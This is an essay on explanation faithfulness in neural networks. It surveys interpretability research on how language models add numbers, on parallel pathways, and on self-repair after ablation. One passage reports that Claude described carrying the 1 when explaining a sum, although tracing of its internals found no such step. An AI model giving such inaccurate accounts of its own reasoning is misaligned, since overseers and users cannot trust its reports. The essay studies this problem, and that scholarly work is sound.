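# Whether neural networks have a single true reasoning process for explanations to match

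## What would it mean for an explanation to match a model's reasoning?

In artificial intelligence research, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation of a model's output reflects how the model reached that output. Researchers contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to a person. The contrast matters most for neural networks, because nobody can look up the reason for an answer in their code. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts on examples, and no programmer writes down the rules. People instead rely on analysis tools or, if the network is a language model, on the model's own written explanation of its answer.

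Researchers usually define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's "true reasoning process". This definition assumes that the model has one. Networks compute through many parts that run in parallel and partly duplicate one another's work, so it is not obvious that the computation contains a particular sequence of steps for an explanation to match.

### How a language model arrives at its next word

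Most language models today are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). Given some text, a transformer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To produce a whole sentence, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts another forward pass.

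The inside of a forward pass works like a running total, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: at the last word of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a head can give a high weight to the position of "Dallas" and bring over some of what the vector there encodes. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the vector by a grid of learned weights and puts each result through a simple non-linear function, and the resulting numbers settle how much of various stored vectors the block adds to the total. Any number or vector that a part of the network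 produces along the way is an activation. Neither sort of component overwrites the vector it receives, so for every layer

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by one more grid of weights to get a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

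Since the components only add, a researcher can split the score for a word such as "Austin" into the amounts that each head and block put in, if one treats a rescaling step inside the network as fixed. It is also possible to split the score by route. Ferrando and colleagues work through a toy transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no feed-forward blocks. Write *x* for the starting vector, and *A* and *B* for what the two heads do to a vector. The first layer turns *x* into *x* + *xA*. The second layer adds its own transformation of that whole sum, and the result is

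*x* + *xA* + *xB* + *xAB*.

The four terms correspond to four routes from input to output, which go past both heads, through either head alone, or through one and then the other. Each extra layer of this kind doubles the count, so ten layers give 1,024 routes. The count alone proves little, because most routes may contribute almost nothing. But the difficulty already appears in the toy case, where the same sum can be described exactly as two steps in sequence or as four parallel routes.

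### Changing the inside to see what happens

Splitting up a score shows how much each part contributed, but not what the network would have done without that part. To find that out, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal value partway through a forward pass, let the rest of the network run, and compare the output with the original. The new value often comes from a run on a different input, a technique called activation patching.

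In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their analysis suggested an intermediate step in which the model activates internal features (patterns of activity associated with a concept) for Texas. They suppressed these features and activated features for California, found by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then output "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the original answer, replacing them should not have changed it to California's capital.

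This is good evidence for that step on that prompt. But the researchers chose the example from their successes. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they did the tracing on a more readable model that copies the original imperfectly. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that some interventions push a network into states it does not reach on ordinary text, and that later components sometimes compensate for the change.

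### Reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it

Language models produce text that looks like reasoning either before or after an answer, and the order makes a large difference.

A chain of thought comes before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The text derives the third side, 13 cm, then adds the sides to get 30 cm. Each token goes back into the model as input, so by the time the model outputs "30", the forward pass can use the 13 already in the text. The written steps can therefore be among the causes of the answer, but this isn't guaranteed, since the network might have reached 30 without them.

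A self-explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have caused it. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead describes two parallel computations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. A model has some access to its earlier computation when it explains an answer, because attention heads can draw on the activations at earlier positions, but it may not have learned to use that access when describing its own methods. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to give explanations by simulating the ones in its training data, and learns to add by a different process.

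Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers about chain of thought by what they assumed. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning faithfully describing the model's internal computation.

### The definition and what it takes for granted

The standard wording of the definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still uses nearly the same words.

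Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility because an explanation can have one without the other. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast. They also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would not show how the model reached its answers. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was correct would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

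Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) acknowledge that the definition of faithfulness leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. They do not answer these questions, but they identify the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions on them. Another is that different parts of an input contribute independently. The most relevant here is the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

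Two models that go through the same process on every input will give the same outputs. The converse, that the same outputs imply the same process, is hard to believe. For example, one program could add two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a stored table, and another by carrying digits. They would agree on every sum, but hardly anyone would say that they add in the same way.

Researchers have relied on the assumption that models with identical predictions share a reasoning process. It justifies a test in which one builds two such models, applies an explanation method to both, and declares the method unfaithful if the explanations differ. Without the assumption, each explanation might be correct about its own model. But the assumption also reduces "reasoning process" to input–output behaviour, which leaves no hidden process for an explanation to uncover. Jacovi and Goldberg reported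 that the field relied on the assumption and left the discussion of its merits for later.

They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some input, and anyone who looks for such an input will find one. They therefore called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable on one region of inputs but not on others.

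This advice is sensible, but a degree of accuracy is still accuracy about something, so the difficulty remains. One common test, sufficiency, checks whether the words an explanation picks out are enough by themselves to produce the prediction. Another, comprehensiveness, checks whether the prediction collapses when someone deletes those words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how measures like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly decides which explanation counts as more faithful. If everyone agreed on what an explanation had to match, there would be some way to tell which measure was wrong.

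### An argument that nothing can be faithful

One can turn the worry into a short argument.

1. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the process by which the model reached its output.
2. An explanation can match the process only if there is one process to match.
3. Trained neural networks have no such single process.
4. So no explanation of a trained network's output can be faithful.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Barez and colleagues come close to the third premise when they write that a sequential narrative captures "at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways", a pathway being a chain of causal influence from input to output, but they do not accept the conclusion. They count an explanation as faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simpler account that gets the important causes and their relations right and leaves out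 the rest. They require four things of a chain of thought: its steps affect the answer, the answer really comes from those steps, no critical cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. Soundness fits awkwardly, as they partly concede, because a faithful report of a model that reasons badly would have to include the bad reasoning. The other three conditions don't require a single line of steps, so an account that listed two pathways could satisfy them.

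In a trivial sense, a network also always has exactly one process, the full list of multiplications and additions in its forward pass. Camburu (2020) notes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that one could explain any prediction by writing out this whole chain of functions, but that no human could use the result. The debate over whether a network has a single true process therefore has to be about processes a person could follow.

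The claim that faithfulness means matching a process is weaker if an explanation only needs to help a reader predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, the principle behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It is also weaker if people's accounts of their own reasons fail the same standard. The claim that a match needs one process is wrong if an explanation can be true at one level of description and false at another, or if a stated reason can be plainly false about what influenced an answer even when many things did. The claim about trained networks depends on how a model adds two numbers, what happens after someone removes a part that seems responsible for a behaviour, and whether a distributed network can contain separate steps. It also depends on whether experiments can single out one algorithm, whether a network might count as running every algorithm, and whether writing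 the reasoning down forces the computation into a single sequence of steps.

### Three different claims behind "no single process"

People who say that a network has no single true reasoning process may mean any of three things, and they often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

People who say a network has no single true reasoning process may mean that it runs several at once, all of them real. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step pathway through Texas alongside a shortcut to "Austin". An explanation that mentions only the pathway through Texas is then incomplete, but one that mentions both pathways can be right.

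People who deny that a network has a single true reasoning process may mean that the process is underdetermined, so that the available evidence fits several incompatible descriptions, although one of them may be correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections) that could each replicate the same behaviour. If the process is underdetermined, an explanation could be faithful without anyone being able to show that it was.

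Or they may mean indeterminacy, where no fact makes one description the right one. Camburu imagines a program that scores film reviews by fixed rules: 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. "Nice" was the only word in the rule that applied, but if it were removed, "good" would keep the score at 0.6 instead of 0. One respected attribution method gives "nice" a weight of 0.4 and "good" a weight of 0.3, while another gives weight only to "nice". We already know every rule, so further investigation cannot settle whether "nice" was the only word that mattered, and Camburu leaves the choice to the user.

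I doubt even this is a pure case.

One can reply that the two methods answer different questions, each with a definite answer. One question is what the program used on this review, and the other is what would matter across altered versions of the review. The example is also about words in the input, so it is weak evidence about which algorithm runs inside a network. Still, indeterminacy is the only one of these claims that would establish the argument's conclusion, because only indeterminacy implies that there is no fact for an explanation to match. Evidence of parallel pathways does not establish indeterminacy, and neither does a failure to tell two circuits apart.

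## Does a model that adds two numbers follow one procedure?

Addition is a good place to look for a single reasoning process because the schoolbook method is a familiar example of one. It solves 36 + 59 in a fixed order: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. There are also only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a network on all of them and record what each part does.

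### Tracing 36 + 59

The neurons in a feed-forward block are the individual numbers it computes before adding its output to the running total. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku's feed-forward blocks. The second network has 30 million features in place of neurons, and only a few features are active on any given text. A person can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

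For a particular prompt, the researchers take the active features, copy the attention weights from the original run and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer's score, and draw a graph with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. The full graph is very large, so they drop the parts that barely affect the answer and group similar features by hand.

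The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

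The pathways combine when the model scores possible answers. One raises the scores of numbers around 92 and the other raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, so both raise the score of 95. This doesn't require a carry. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer.

Each pathway is a short sequence of steps because a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two digits. Roughly speaking, a feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect, in a single step, that two digits add up to 5. It would have to activate for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two sums, taken together, are the same as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these would also pass the threshold, even though neither adds up to 5. The network therefore needs intermediate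 features for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, before it can represent the sum. So the traced computation runs two pathways in parallel, each with its own sequence of steps.

### What the interventions confirmed

The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size pathway stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The pathways are separate in Claude itself, but their labels are only approximately right.

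The feature for a 6 plus a 9 also activates when the model is about to write the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998. This would be hard to explain if the feature were only a memorised response to sums in a particular format.

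The method takes the attention weights as given, so the graph cannot explain why the network drew on particular positions in the text. Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the final output. A feature in the substitute network can also feed any later layer directly, which makes short routes more prominent in the graph. A long chain in the original model could then look like several short parallel pathways, so some of the parallelism may come from the tool.

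### What the model reported

Claude explained its answer with the schoolbook method, but it doesn't add that way when it completes a bare sum. To check whether it adds differently in conversation, the researchers traced the 95 in the conversation and found the same set of features as in the bare sum.

Claude's account is partly right, since the last-digit pathway does combine a 6 with a 9, but the graph contains no carried 1 and no separate addition of 3 and 5. Barez and colleagues say the model omits its shortcuts, and they describe explanations of this type as lossy rather than false. That seems too generous, because the model also reported a step that the tracing did not find. A carry could in principle occur in the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce, although the two pathways give the right answer without one. Barez and colleagues also use the case as evidence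 about chains of thought, but Claude wrote this account after giving its answer.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock?

Two other studies looked inside models as they did arithmetic, and their conclusions sound incompatible.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B, using activation patching to locate a circuit. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation on arithmetic prompts, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by comparing the right answer's score with the highest score.

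Within those later blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of them follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. The prompt "226 – 68 =" fits this rule and several others, and their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor run a robust algorithm.

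The researchers tested this by sorting neurons by type of rule and removing one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. This is decent evidence that the rules matter, but the standard for labeling neurons was loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if the sums that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the rule covered, and 91% of the important neurons got a label. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves.

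Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how the models represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number varies partly along a straight line, according to the number's size, and partly around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 all sit at the same point on the circle with period 10. They call the combined shape a helix.

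They propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, which is known as the Clock algorithm. Here is how it would go for 36 + 59:

- On the circle with period 10, 36 sits six tenths of the way round (216°) and 59 sits nine tenths of the way round (324°). The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. That is five tenths of the way round, so the sum ends in 5.
- On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, which is the position of 95.

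Neighbouring numbers on the larger circle are only 3.6° apart, so with a little noise it gives only a rough size. Without noise, it would seem to be enough to identify a number, with the straight line to tell 95 from 195. Neighbours on the smaller circle are 36° apart, so the last digit is much easier to read. This split between rough size and last digit is close to the one in Claude.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for possible answers. To test for the sum helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations at the last position with values calculated from the helix. At some layers this worked better than a generic statistical summary with three times as many numbers.

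They could not find the step in the middle. To rotate one angle by another, the network would need something like

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

and they suspect that the feed-forward blocks compute this, but they were unable to isolate it. So the evidence for the helices before and after the addition is much stronger than the evidence for how the network gets from one to the other.

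### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies share two models and examine many of the same feed-forward neurons, so they aren't simply describing different models. The main difference is that Nikankin and colleagues ask which sums activate a neuron, while Kantamneni and Tegmark ask what the neuron reads from the vector it receives. A neuron that activates when a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and it can do so by reading the circle with period 10, so both descriptions would be correct.

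Kantamneni and Tegmark provide some support for this. They took the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and modelled the input to each as a straight line plus waves with the four periods. When they put these modelled values back into the network, it performed about 75% as well as with the real ones. Many of the heuristics are therefore probably readings of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues had already considered earlier evidence of such waves and regarded it as real but partial.

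Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "algorithm". If a set of rules covers every last digit and every size range, it is unclear what more a procedure would need. Another part is factual and concerns how much the helix leaves out. Something other than the helix must account for the missing quarter of the performance, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock might be one method in an ensemble. The helix also doesn't explain all arithmetic. It did worse than a generic summary on integer division, on multiplying by 1.5 and on solving a simple equation, and Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

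All the models in these two studies read a number such as 36 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it must need extra steps to combine them. A finding about how one model adds may therefore not apply to another.

### Same answers, different algorithms

The Model Assumption, that models with the same predictions share a reasoning process, fails for real networks as well as for imagined programs. The counterexample comes from much smaller networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around as hours do, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers first proposed the Clock algorithm for one-layer transformers trained on this task. But, as Kantamneni and Tegmark recount, Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some of these transformers use a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

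The Clock needs to multiply, as the formula above shows. The Pizza algorithm goes through half the angle instead, and the feed-forward block then turns cos(½(*a* + *b*)) into cos(*a* + *b*) by something like numerical integration, in which many small contributions add up to the right curve. A network can get a half-angle by addition alone, because

cos *a* + cos *b* = 2 cos(½(*a* − *b*)) cos(½(*a* + *b*)).

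The drawback is the extra factor, cos(½(*a* − *b*)), which shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. A network that relied on this sum would get almost no signal for those pairs and would have to use other circles.

Modular addition has one right answer for each pair of numbers, so any two networks that have mastered it give the same answers, whichever algorithm they use. Someone could defend the Model Assumption by requiring identical probabilities too, since a network's confidence might depend on the distance between the numbers under one algorithm and not the other. But separately trained networks almost never have identical probabilities, so the assumption would then apply to hardly any real pair of models. The example also counts against indeterminacy, at least for these networks, because researchers could tell the two algorithms apart by looking inside.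 This suggests there was a fact about which one a network was using.

### Can text describe only one pathway?

Barez and colleagues claim that a sequential narrative captures at most one pathway, because models compute in parallel while text puts one step after another.

The most direct evidence that Barez and colleagues cite is a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues, which found that several pathways generate the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the written reasoning at best reflects only part of the computation and often loses information about it. The study tested only multi-step questions about which categories things belong to, and Barez and colleagues warn that findings from a model of this size may not carry over to larger models with different training. Their own examples, such as a model that handles 24 ÷ 3 by recalling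 the fact and computing the division at the same time, are partly conjecture.

The evidence from larger models is suggestive but addresses a slightly different question. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku on almost every prompt they investigated. When the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, one pathway runs from his name to basketball and another runs from the word "sport" to sports in general. These results concern the forward pass that produces an answer, not how a long chain of thought relates to the computation behind it.

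A forward pass goes through its layers in order, so the contrast between a parallel network and sequential text is also too simple. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes studies in which early layers identify an intermediate item and later layers use it, much as in the Dallas example. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything down. The survey also covers shortcuts that go straight from question to answer. In one study, models did almost three times worse after the researchers removed the shortcuts from the questions. Step-by-step computation and shortcuts occur in the same networks, so an explanation might have to mention both.

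A sentence can describe two parallel pathways, as in "I estimated that the total was about 92, separately worked out that it ended in 5, and answered 95." The words come in sequence, but the steps they describe don't have to, just as a recipe can tell you to make the sauce while the pasta boils. So the claim that a narrative captures at most one pathway is false if it is about text as such. Barez and colleagues are more convincing when they add that models often write only one narrative, which is a claim about what models do.

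Length can limit an explanation, depending on how much detail one wants. A description of the 4,587 modelled neurons in GPT-J, at ten words each, would run to about 46,000 words, the length of a short book, and still leave out how the neurons interact. Lindsey and colleagues think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully, and they regard their own diagrams as simplifications. But an explanation in terms of the sum's rough size and last digit takes only one sentence.

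Neither length nor the number of pathways can explain why Claude described carrying the 1, because a correct account would have been about as short as the one it gave. The remaining explanations are that the model lacks access to its own method or that it hasn't been trained to use that access. Its training data must contain many descriptions of carrying and very few of this unusual method. If training is the problem, better training might fix it, but the early results are mixed. Barez and colleagues cite Tanneru and colleagues, who tried to train models to give more faithful reasoning and only partly succeeded. On complex problems, the models often went back to explanations that sounded plausible but did not describe what caused the answer.

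## What happens when a part that seems responsible is removed?

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude's answer to 36 + 59 changed from 95 to 98, as one would expect if the answer depended on those features. But in several well-studied cases, researchers removed the components that seemed to produce an answer, and the network still gave the same answer.

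### Direct and total effects

An ablation removes a component's contribution. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, its average output over some set of texts, or its output on an unrelated text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They used averages instead, which remove only what varies from one text to the next.

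A component can directly raise the right answer's score, and it can also supply information that later components use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a component's direct effect from its total effect. Researchers measure the direct effect by changing the component's output while holding every other component at its value from the original run. They measure the total effect by making the same change and letting the later components respond.

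McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, because later components changed their contributions, which made up for much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Without it, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also damage later components that use it.

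Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by subtraction:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to "John", and three "name mover"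 heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

The name movers had the largest positive direct effects, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. Other heads, which normally did not do this job, now raised the score of "Mary". The researchers gave the name "backup heads" to the eight with the most influence. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four were a mixed group, including two that attended equally to both names.

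In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 of Chinchilla 7B, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues guessed that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

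A search that removes one head at a time tends to miss backups, because removing a backup changes little while the main heads still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead measures how much a head's influence grows once the main heads are removed. To test this measure, the paper compared it with how much each head actually compensated, which is the extra drop in performance when the head is frozen so that it cannot respond. The two were positively correlated in 11 of 12 test cases, which covered name movers and three other types of head.

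Wang and colleagues describe how a circuit can look complete when it isn't. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either succeeds. A researcher who finds only one will see that it reproduces the model's behaviour and may stop there. Removing the same parts from the proposed circuit and from the full model can reveal the omission, because the two should still behave alike if the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues' own circuit passed this check for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left a difference of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, or 87% of the original gap between the names.

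### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models and looked for self-repair on ordinary text rather than on one type of sentence. They found it for many late-layer heads, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. A model could make up for the loss of the same head almost fully on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

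Part of the recovery after a head is removed comes from rescaling rather than from other components compensating. Before the network computes its final scores, it divides the running total of its components' outputs by a number that grows with the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution counts for more. Suppose the right answer's score is 15, of which the head contributed 0.5. Without the head it would be 14.5, but if the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, it becomes 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

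Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. If a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neurons from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the sentences about Mary and John, two heads that lower the scores of names other heads have already promoted explain 39% of the self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023).

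Only backup heads give the network a second way to reach the answer. When the normalization divisor shrinks or a later component stops subtracting from the answer's score, the score stays high even though nothing has replaced the missing head. Self-repair alone therefore does not show that the network had an alternative route.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that networks contain backups because many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also signals that the job is done. If one ablates that head, the signal never arrives and a later head does the job. In support, they found that the backup heads move names on some ordinary text, and also when given the input that the name movers normally receive. As evidence against their idea, they cite an informal observation that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time, did not seem to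 have backups. That observation may not hold for every model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 3.6% of the behaviour in GPT-2-large, although in four other models the five heads mattered on their own.

### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and nobody trained the network to behave sensibly in that state. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, then found that the shrinking divisor was a side effect of the arithmetic. They warn that other apparent repairs might also be side effects. The effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small model, they looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's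 output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

Research from 2026 suggests that ablation exaggerates or misdescribes compensation but does not create all of it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tested GPT-2 small and four instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests). It argues that compensation is a fixed feature of the network, not an emergency mechanism that starts when a researcher breaks something. In its account, the size of a component's signal varies from prompt to prompt, and an ablation sets it to one particular value, or "dose". The response is linear over the range of doses that ordinary text produces. The paper also notes that the usual way of measuring direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output, which may be why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

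Compensation also occurs when a part is only weakened. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Storing their weights less precisely weakened these heads, and the rest of the network partly compensated. The compensation came from the same sources that earlier work found in ablations: weaker suppression, larger contributions from other components, and the change in the divisor.

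The best evidence from newer models concerns components that counteract each other without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer added output in the same direction as what was missing, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such extreme changes create states that never occur in normal use.

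The counteraction develops during training. In one model it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next layer, which can use more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this idea directly. Their explanation also can't cover all self-repair, because they found no such pattern in GPT-2, which has the best-known backup heads.

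So the amount of repair in an ablation experiment depends partly on how the researcher did the ablation. But networks do contain components with overlapping functions and components that adjust to one another, and researchers can observe both in less artificial conditions.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever that answer's score is at least 3, and two routes can each add 4 to that score.

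In the simplest arrangement, both routes run and the score is 8. Removing either route lowers the score to 4, so the answer stays the same. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the answer changes.

Now suppose that B adds nothing while A is running, and adds 4 if A is missing. The score starts at 4. It stays at 4 if either part is removed alone, because B adds 4 when A is missing and A still adds its 4 without B. If both are removed, the score is 0.

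Philosophers of causation have long discussed both patterns. A natural test for whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it, an idea that David Lewis developed into a theory in 1973. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard problem for this theory to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each throw is enough to break it. If either of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, and it corresponds to the network in which both routes run. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle before Billy's can. This is preemption, and it corresponds to the network in which B is a backup.

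In both networks, removing A or B alone leaves the answer unchanged, and removing both changes it. A researcher who only watches the answer can't tell the networks apart. The score distinguishes them, because removing A lowers it from 8 to 4 if both routes run but leaves it at 4 if B is a backup. By the formula for self-repair, the overdetermined network has none and the network with a backup has 4 points. An answer can therefore stay the same after an ablation without any self-repair, because the original score was higher than the answer required.

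Mueller classes backup heads as preemption. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because contributions usually add up and each one measurably changes the score. Results from models that process both pictures and text support his point about scores, but they also show how little an answer may depend on any one part. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined cases where a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. Some attention heads promote the learned answer, and ablating them as a group changes the model's answer in some cases. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating one head lowered the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, but in 85.5% of the cases where ablating the group changed the answer, no single head's ablation did.

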